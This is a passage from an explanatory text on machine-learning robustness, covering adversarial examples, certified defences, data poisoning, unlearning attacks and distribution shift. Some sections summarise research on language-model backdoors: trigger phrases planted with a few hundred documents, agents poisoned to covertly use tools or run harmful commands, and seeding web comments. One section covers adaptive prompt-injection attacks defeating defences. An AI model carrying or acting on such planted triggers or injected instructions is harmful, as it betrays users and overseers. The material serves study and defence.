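If a linear model multiplies each of 100 features by 0.1 and adds the results, an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can shift the score by up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, by moving every feature the full amount in the same direction. If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the shift has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. An input that scores 0.8 above the decision threshold is therefore safe from random noise, which would have to shift the score by eight standard deviations, but not from the attacker.

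The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of features, so it is 10 for 100 features and 100 for 10,000. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, it would be about 55.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed the effect on real data in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the test images. When they used the model's weights to shift each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most favoured the wrong digit, the error rate rose to 99%.

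They also tested random noise as a defence. A neural network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Networks trained on digits randomly altered within the same budget still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on attacked digits cut the figure to 17.9%.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues turned this defence into a general method. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

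min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. This is also a case of distributionally robust optimisation, with the attacker's budget setting how far the distribution can move. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the allowed set.
2. Calculate how a slight change to each feature would affect the loss.
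3. Move every feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any feature that has exceeded the budget back to its limit, and repeat from step 2.

The outer step then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered input. The next attack targets the updated model, so the altered inputs change throughout training.

The clinic's model has one adjustable parameter, the cut-off for the reading. Suppose 100 non-carriers have readings between 9 and 10, and 5 of them are ill. Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 9 would keep the 180 ill carriers on the referral list under attack and reduce mistakes from 1,380 to 1,295. But without an attack, the clinic would refer 95 more well patients and only 5 more ill ones, so its mistakes would rise from 1,200 to 1,290. Adversarial training usually involves a similar trade-off.

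The inner search could miss the worst input because a network's loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks had very similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though a rare higher peak could still exist. Networks trained against an attack that takes a single large step learned to resist that attack but remained vulnerable to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

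The table shows how their larger CIFAR-10 network performed after adversarial training, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale (written 8/255).

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step, using the network itself | 56.1% |
| 7 steps of PGD, using the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20 steps of PGD, using the network itself | 45.8% |
| 7 steps of PGD, using a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
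| 7 steps of PGD, using an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on unaltered images. A test that used only the ordinarily trained copy would have made the defence look almost perfect. The method also needs much more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much.

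### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Measuring accuracy under attack shows only whether particular attacks fail, whereas randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee of robustness. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs f on each copy and returns the most common class.

If f returns the top class with probability p_A and the next most likely class with probability p_B, Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than R can alter the smoothed prediction, where

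R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, R is an ℓ2 length, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the classifier that would be easiest to fool. If 90% of the noisy copies get class A, the worst case is that the other 10% all lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker moves the input straight towards it. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the original input, a distance of 0.64. Until the altered input crosses it, more than half of its noisy copies still get class A. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about f than these probabilities.

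The certificate doesn't cover longer changes, which the attacker's budget may allow. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, for a total length of up to 1.74, well beyond 0.64. Rotating an image slightly can also change many pixels by large amounts.

A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. 40% of carriers are well, and the smoothed model might consistently refer one of them. If someone has altered the training records, the certified prediction may be the one the attacker wanted.

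The probabilities are also estimates, so certifying a single prediction requires running the network many times. If the network assigns all of 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, the designer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies in the same class, the radius rises only to about 1.9.

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius.

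| ℓ2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute these errors to linearity. Designers build neural networks from parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, so many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output, as in the 100-feature example. The success of their one-step attack, which treats the network as linear, supports this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against it. The paper found that an input and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This rules out the simplest version of the theory,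 in which the network is linear all the way from one input to the other, but small changes can still add up when the network's slope changes between the two.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that models rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile. For inputs x with labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature φ useful if the average of y × φ(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including faint textures that people do not notice and an attacker can easily reverse.

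Their main experiment isolates these fragile features:

1. Take an image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as a cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary model classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog to people.
4. Train a new model on a dataset made entirely of such images, and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

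The new model had good accuracy on the ordinary test images. It could only have learned to classify them from the small alterations, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to tell cats from dogs. This also explains why attacks transfer between models, because models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features.

But some adversarial inputs don't depend on predictive features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared each attacked model with four others trained in the same way from different random starting values. They call an alteration a bug if it fools only the attacked model. When they created inputs with such bugs and then flipped, cropped or slightly rotated them, the model returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time. After the same changes to inputs from an ordinary attack, the model still gave the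 attacker's chosen label 95% of the time. Bugs were common when only very small alterations were allowed, but when larger ones were allowed, most attacks changed predictive features.

Whether an attack exploits a bug or a predictive feature affects how much accuracy a defence must sacrifice. Removing a bug need not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, but a model that ignores a predictive feature loses useful information. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protected well against bugs but failed once the perturbation budget was large enough to change the predictive features the model still used.

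Too little data is another possible cause. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies two classes whose features follow normal distributions around different averages. In this setting, one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust classifier needs many more. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives the minimum number of examples as proportional to √d, where d is the number of features. A class average estimated from one example has small errors in every feature. These hardly affect ordinary accuracy because they tend to cancel out, but an attacker can exploit all of them together. Consistent with this, many of the leading defences for the image dataset CIFAR-10 add at least 20 million synthetic images to its 50,000 training images.

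A newer explanation is that the images a network assigns to a class vary in far more dimensions than real photographs of that class do. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. By one measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If nearly every direction leads to an image the network calls a cat, any photograph of a dog is close to one. Across 18 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions were more robust. This correlation doesn't show that either causes the other, since adversarial training could produce both.

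These explanations are mostly compatible. A model can add up many weak features, some predictive and others learned from chance patterns in a small dataset, and an attacker can exploit both kinds.

### Protection against several kinds of change

Which features are fragile depends on the threat model. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) study a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, while the weak features are each slightly correlated with it.

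Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with an average of +0.2 or −0.2, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum identifies the class 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 can reverse the average of every weak feature but can't flip the strong one. An ℓ1 budget of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature, but it can shift the sum of the weak ones by only 2, which barely affects its accuracy. A classifier therefore needs the strong feature to resist the ℓ∞ attack and the weak ones to resist the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

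The effect is less extreme on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several attacks at once, using either the most damaging altered version of each image or all the altered versions. The error was usually 5–10 percentage points higher than for a network trained and tested on one kind of attack. Combining two networks that each resist a different attack may not help either, because the combination can be vulnerable to both. Mixing a little pixel noise with a small rotation also did more damage than using only the more harmful of the two.

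### Testing by attackers who know the defence

Many defences have looked strong because their designers tested them with attacks that the defences happened to disrupt. PGD relies on gradients, so a defence that makes gradients useless, for example by rounding the input, can stop PGD without removing the harmful inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all of which their designers claimed could withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on making gradients useless, and attackers could get around this, for example by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

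Adversarial training can also make a network seem more robust than it is. Tramèr and Boneh trained a handwritten-digit classifier on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and it appeared to resist all three, but attacks that didn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and also records stronger results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Several published defences score below 2%, including one at 0.00%, but a version of the network that Mądry and colleagues introduced scores 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they originally reported.

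Even a good standard test such as AutoAttack can be misleading. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an addition to trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal features. It improved accuracy under AutoAttack on all three networks below, but an attack adapted to the addition reversed every gain.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
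|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

A score under attack is thus an upper limit on a model's true robustness, and a stronger attack may later lower it. Certificates avoid this uncertainty within their radius, but certified models lose more accuracy.

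### Leading scores and the limits of scale

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024, with ordinary models. The table shows the leading models. The first two rows give results under the strongest known attack for each model, and the last two give results under AutoAttack alone.

| Test | Budget | Leading model | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
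|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Both MeanSparse figures in the last column may be too high, because attacks adapted to it lowered its accuracy elsewhere. For comparison, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard scores 94.78% without an attack and 0.0% under one.

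The gap between 94.78% and 93.68% understates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the robust network is much larger and had 300 million extra training images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, or a similar one when no exact match was available. On average, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by 7.6 percentage points in the main CIFAR-10 test, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. These comparisons are rough, because about half used a similar design rather than the same one, and the published figures came from models trained with different methods.

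Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading CIFAR-10 network, studied how much its accuracy under attack could improve with more computing power. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted a formula relating the loss to model size, amount of data and image quality. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the roughly 10²¹ operations used for their best network, and a better training method could change it.

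Human performance also levelled off near 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled the best network, and estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels. For example, an altered horse might look more like another animal to people too. A network could then get a perfect score only by giving answers that people would consider wrong, so part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself.

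Work from 2026 gives little reason to expect that scale alone will close the remaining gap. Salvatore and colleagues found that even in the most robust networks they studied, classes still occupied far more dimensions than real photographs do. In Bunzel's comparison, the accuracy gap on unaltered images had narrowed over the years, but robust models from 2024 still averaged more than 13 points below the best ordinary model on ImageNet.

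### Why text needs a different threat model

Attackers write prompts to get around language models' safeguards, or hide instructions in documents that a model will read. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Those papers typically used fixed lists of old attacks or automated searches that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing resources, so the results show that the defences can fail but don't establish the resources an ordinary attacker would need to defeat them.

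A norm budget describes attacks on text poorly because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. Adding "not" is a small edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. An attacker writing a prompt also has no original input to stay close to. A threat model for text therefore has to specify which parts of the input the attacker controls, how many attempts they get and what they want the model to do.

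Searching for attacks is also harder, because gradients show how to adjust a number slightly but don't reliably show which word to substitute. People are often better than automated methods at finding attacks, which is unusual in this field. Nasr and colleagues therefore included a contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario.

### Whether real attackers would bother

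Some critics object that real attackers don't need imperceptible changes. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past an automatic filter can crop it, cover part of it or add a border, and it doesn't matter if the result looks odd. Someone who can edit the clinic's records could replace a patient's whole blood test instead of lowering one reading by 1 unit.

Resistance to small input changes doesn't make a system secure, because an attacker will use any method that works. The clinic would protect itself better by controlling who can edit its records than by moving its cut-off. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy for everyone, which is hard to justify if nobody is likely to alter the inputs.

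Small changes matter when someone checks the input or when the input must keep its original function. A lab technician might question a reading that had dropped from 30 to 2, but not one that had dropped from 10.4 to 9.6. A malicious program altered to avoid detection still has to run. Tramèr and Boneh mention malware detectors, ad-blockers and voice assistants as systems where such attacks are a security risk.

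Small budgets are also useful for testing because a model that fails within one will fail against any stronger attacker who can make the same changes. Passing the test doesn't show that the model can withstand larger or different changes. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ budget as a convenient stand-in for changes that people would not notice, and called for better measures of similarity.

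## Attackers who change the training data

An attacker who can edit the clinic's training file doesn't need to alter each patient's blood readings, because changing what the model learns affects every later patient. Poisoning the training data can leave people missing, as privacy-driven selection does, or diagnoses wrong, as label noise does, but the attacker chooses which people or diagnoses are affected.

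An attacker can insert false records, change the labels of real ones, or remove them. The table compares these attacks with random label noise and shows how few changes an attacker would need to push marker carriers' apparent risk below 50%, which would stop their referral.

| Change to the file | Records affected | Carriers' apparent risk | Does the clinic refer carriers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% | Yes |
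| 20% of all labels flip at random | 2,000 | 56% | Yes |
| Attacker inserts false records of healthy carriers | 401 | 49.98% | No |
| Attacker removes ill carriers | 401 | 49.97% | No |
| Attacker relabels ill carriers as healthy | 201 | 49.95% | No |

The 401 false records are 3.9% of the enlarged file. They raise the clinic's mistakes from 1,200 to 1,600, while five times as many random errors change no decisions.

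These attacks lower the model's accuracy, so a test on trustworthy records would expose them. Other attacks plant what is often called a backdoor, a learned response to a trigger, and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. Suppose the clinic's records include a booking code, and an attacker adds 50 false records of healthy carriers who all share a code that no real patient has. A flexible model would learn that carriers with this code are healthy. The attacker could later assign the code to a chosen patient to keep them off the referral list, while other carriers' estimated risk would stay at 60%.

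### Why corrections for random errors fail

Corrections for selection and label noise rely on rates that the designer can measure and that don't change in response to the correction. Suppose the clinic knows that 20% of its patients carry the marker and notices that carriers make up 23% of the poisoned file. Importance weighting would reduce the weight of every carrier's record by the same factor, whether the record is true or false, so the carriers' apparent risk would stay just below 50%. A transition matrix would not help either. If an earlier check had shown that the doctors never misdiagnose anyone, the matrix would correct nothing, because the false records come from the attacker and the doctors are still making no mistakes.

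Discarding suspicious records can make things worse. Co-teaching and similar methods keep the records with the smallest losses, which works when wrong labels are random, but the attacker's records form a pattern. In the poisoned file, the label "healthy" on a carrier has a slightly smaller loss than the label "ill". If the clinic discarded records in order of loss, starting with the largest, it would drop all 1,600 ill patients before any false records.

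*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports a similar reversal for triggers. Models generally learn trigger-planting records more easily than clean ones, so most of the records with the lowest losses are poisoned. Some clean records have equally low losses, so no fixed cut-off separates the two. The proposed defence repeatedly selects low-loss records and trains a model on them, which strengthens the planted response, then uses that model to find the poisoned records in the full dataset. The final model is trained on the remaining records, which *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) notes should contain almost no poison.

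### How many documents it takes to plant a trigger

If the clinic had ten times as many patients, an attacker would need about 4,000 false records, because they have to outweigh true records of the same kind. False records containing a trigger that never appears in clean data have no true records to outweigh, which may be why the number needed can stay almost constant as the dataset grows.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained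 about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

In fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

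The result has a narrow scope. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted response survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is different from stealing data, and that the leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a more complex behaviour by fine-tuning AI agents to secretly use a software tool when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack never worked with fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data.

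Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted response was a harmful command, and the trigger was text that could appear in an ordinary request. In 32 attempts per prompt, agents with 0.6 billion parameters produced the command at least once on 13% of prompts, compared with 52% for agents with 1.7 billion parameters and 93% for those with 4 billion.

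However, 0.1% of the text for the largest model was about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five settings that Hu and colleagues tried. Their other runs don't show whether a larger fixed number would be enough at every model size. With 50,000 documents and a rarer trigger, single runs at the three model sizes had success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival. They found that larger models kept less of the resulting bias after fine-tuning on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, and all their models were small, so we can't safely assume that either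 trend holds for the largest models.

The damage from attacks on a model's overall quality does depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

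### Checking where records come from

The clinic's best defence is to compare its file with its appointment list. If it checked 100 records at random, it would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 401 false ones. Removed patients would appear on the list but not in the file. To find changed labels, the clinic would have to compare the file with the doctors' original notes.

Nobody can check every page of web text this way. Graf and colleagues simulated what happens to text that a stranger posts in web page comments. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. About 0.13% of attempts would therefore reach the training data, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Advertisements were not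 workable because the crawlers don't capture their main text.

Outlier filters can catch unusual records, but the clinic's false records are identical to those of real healthy carriers. Attacks on language models can be similarly hard to filter out, because the most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments described the planted rule in ordinary prose, which gave a filter little to detect. Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by asking a person to approve risky commands.

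### Limiting the influence of each record

A robust average limits how far any record can move the result, for example by clipping every value at a limit τ. A higher limit keeps more of the honest extreme values but gives each false record more influence. Halder and colleagues work out the best compromise. Let p be the poisoned share, and suppose that clipping honest values causes an error proportional to τ^(−β), while the poison adds an error proportional to p × τ^γ. With the best choice of τ, the total error is proportional to

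p^(β/(β + γ))

If β = 2 and γ = 1, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 1,000 cuts the error by a factor of 100. Clipping would not help the clinic, because a diagnosis is either 0 or 1 and the false records contain no extreme values.

Voting limits each record's influence in a different way. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the following method:

1. A fixed rule divides the records into k parts. Each record's place depends only on its own contents, so adding or removing other records can't move it.
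2. The designer trains a separate model on each part.
3. The final prediction is the class that gets the most votes.

Inserting or removing a record affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction stays the same after any combination of insertions and removals up to

(n₁ − n₂)/2

rounded down. If ties go to the runner-up, the designer subtracts one vote from the lead first. A prediction that wins by 40 votes to 10 can withstand 15 changes, or 14 if ties go against it. Changing a record counts twice, as a removal and an insertion. The certificate holds whatever the false records contain.

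If the clinic splits its original 10,000 records among 51 models, each part has about 39 carriers, and in roughly 46 of the 51 parts most of the carriers are ill. The certificate then guarantees the prediction against up to 20 inserted or removed records, or 10 changed labels, which is far fewer than the 401 false records in the example.

Using more models allows larger certificates but leaves each model with less training data. The table shows the results for Levine and Feizi's method. The last column gives the number of changes that at least half the test images could provably withstand.

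| Data | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, label changes only | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

The last row is much better because, if the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn general features from all the unlabelled images. For unrestricted attacks on CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers only nine changes out of 50,000 images, which is small given the large loss of accuracy.

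A better voting scheme may not improve on this by much. If a model needs n records to be accurate, N records can support only N/n accurate models, and an attacker who controls half of those models can decide the vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

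According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against triggers that have no effect without poisoned training data. Newer methods cover attackers who alter both the training data and the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines voting or private training with noise added to the input, and tests the result on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) allows separate limits on the number of poisoned records and on how far each one can change.

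### What differential privacy guarantees

If training is ε-differentially private, one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so k false records can multiply it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose the clinic subtracts the number of well carriers from the number of ill ones, gets 400, and adds random noise. It refers carriers if the total is above zero. Adding noise with scale 1/ε from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak) gives ε-differential privacy. The table shows the results for ε = 0.01.

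| False records of healthy carriers | Chance that the clinic refers nobody |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 6.8% |
| 300 | 18.4% |
| 401 | 50.5% |

Every 100 false records multiply the chance by about 2.7. To guarantee that 401 false records would at most double it, the clinic would need an ε of about 0.0017. But the noise required for that ε would stop referrals a quarter of the time even without an attack.

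*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves a general version of this limit. Its attack score measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If the score is never negative, changing k records can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. Halving the expected score takes at least 70 records at ε = 0.01 and 7 at ε = 0.1, but the bound allows one record to halve it at ε = 1. At ε = 5, the level in Demelius and colleagues' comparison of private and ordinary training, one record could in theory cut it by 99%.

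Differential privacy with a failure allowance, δ, gives weaker protection, because enough poisoned records might let the attacker fully achieve their goal. Ma and colleagues' attacks did less damage than the theory allows. This could mean that private training protects better than its guarantee suggests, or that stronger attacks exist.

### When people ask for deletion

The guarantees from voting and differential privacy cover records removed for any reason, as well as false ones. Machine unlearning, which updates a trained model as if it had never seen a deleted record, involves the same mathematical question of how much a model can change when a few records change. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) handles poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy in one framework.

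*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) examines the most damage that people could deliberately cause through lawful deletion requests. It distinguishes collective requesters, who know the whole training set and can coordinate, from individual requesters, who decide separately using only their own record and the model. Either kind can be adaptive, meaning that they see each updated model before choosing the next deletion.

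The proofs use a simple model that stores the correct label for each group in its training data and guesses for any group it has not seen. Deletions therefore raise the error rate only if they remove a whole group. Suppose two equally common groups have about N/2 records each, and the requesters can delete N/2 records. Removing either group raises the error rate by 25 percentage points, because the model then guesses for half the population.

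Collective requesters know which group has fewer records. They fail only when both groups are too large to remove, which happens about a quarter of the time, so the expected increase in error is 18.75 points. Individual requesters don't know which group is smaller and succeed half the time, so the expected increase is 12.5 points. Coordination makes the requests 1.5 times as harmful. In another example, with three groups, reacting to updates made individual requests at least 1.064 times as harmful. Cianfarani and Cohen did not establish how large either advantage could be in other settings.

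They also tested deletions on a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some requesters ranked the images by an approximate Shapley value, which measures how much an image adds to accuracy on average across many possible training sets. The table shows the network's accuracy after 9,000 deletions, with full retraining after every 1,000.

| Order of deletion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
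| Most valuable first, ranked once | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, ranked again after each update | 62.7% |

The requesters in the third row gain by waiting for updates because ranking by Shapley value is only a rule of thumb, and it works better when they repeat it. This is consistent with the proof that, with full retraining, the best collective requesters gain nothing by waiting, since someone with the whole training set could run all the updates privately and submit the final list at once.

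Researchers often test unlearning methods by deleting random records, which leaves the mix of data roughly unchanged. If 401 random patients left the clinic's file, about 80 would be carriers and 48 of those would be ill, so carriers' estimated risk would stay at about 60%. If 401 ill carriers left, that estimate would fall just below 50% and referrals would stop. A method that passes the random test could still fail when deletion requests have something in common.

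The fall to 62.7% shows that this much damage is possible, but it doesn't predict what will happen in practice. It required access to the full training set and a deliberate effort to do harm. When individual requesters estimated the value of their images without seeing the rest of the training set, they did less damage than random deletion, probably because their estimates were poor. With SCRUB, a faster method that only approximates retraining, accuracy fell much less. The experiments used only one dataset and one network design, and the company did nothing to replace the missing images.

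Deletion can also expose people whose data remains. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that publishes the median of an odd number of values. If someone with a value above the median deletes their record, the published figure can drop to the next value down, which belongs to another person. The paper also describes a task that is safe to perform once with differential privacy, but a few people could reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting their own records one at a time. This would work even if the organisation retrained perfectly after each request.

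### Whether a data strike is an attack

In a data strike, people withhold their data from a company to put pressure on it, for example by coordinating deletion requests. If poisoning means changing the training records in order to change what a model learns, then a strike intended to make the model worse is poisoning. It affects the model in the same way as an intruder deleting the same records.

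But the strikers remove only their own data, openly, and add nothing false. The model then accurately reflects the records that the company is still allowed to use. If it loses accuracy because people exercised their freedom to leave, that loss is better described as a consequence of depending on them than as a security failure. Cianfarani and Cohen note that coordinated deletion can even be beneficial if it removes harmful behaviour from a model.

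The case for calling a strike an attack is strongest when the strike harms other people. If 401 ill carriers left the clinic's file in protest, the other 799 would lose their referrals too. That gives the clinic a reason to find other data or stop relying on the model, but not to refuse the deletion requests. Deception is a clearer sign of an attack. Someone who submits false records intending to withdraw them later, or requests deletions in other people's names, is attacking the system even if each request looks lawful.

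Defences against poisoning, such as voting and differential privacy, would weaken a data strike just as they weaken an attack. A company that adopts them for security therefore also reduces the bargaining power of the people whose data it uses.

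## Distribution shift and training for the worst case

The clinic's model can also start to fail even when its records are complete and correct and nobody is attacking it, because its future patients may differ from those it learned from. Hospitals serve different people. In the US intensive-care records used in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), one hospital has younger patients and more African American patients than average, while another has older patients. Over time, illnesses spread, treatments improve, and people who know how a model makes its decisions may change their behaviour.

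The table shows how four such changes could affect the clinic if it keeps referring everyone with the marker. The last column gives the fewest mistakes that any rule based on the marker could make after each change.

| Change | Patients with the marker | Their risk | Others' risk | Mistakes | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 60% | 5% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| New hospital with twice as many carriers | 4,000 | 60% | 5% | 1,900 | 1,900 |
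| Later year in which the illness is twice as common | 3,048 | 79% | 12% | 1,448 | 1,448 |
| Preventive treatment that halves carriers' risk | 2,000 | 30% | 5% | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| 500 well patients raise their readings to get a referral | 2,500 | 48% | 5% | 1,700 | 1,600 |

At the new hospital, the marker is more common but indicates the same risk. Mistakes rise because carriers are harder to classify than other patients, and a model retrained on the new hospital's records would make just as many. The treatment lowers a carrier's risk below the 50% threshold, so the clinic could avoid 800 of its 1,800 mistakes by referring nobody. In the other two rows, both the marker's frequency and the risk it indicates change, although in the later year the old rule happens to remain the best one.

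### What the inputs can reveal

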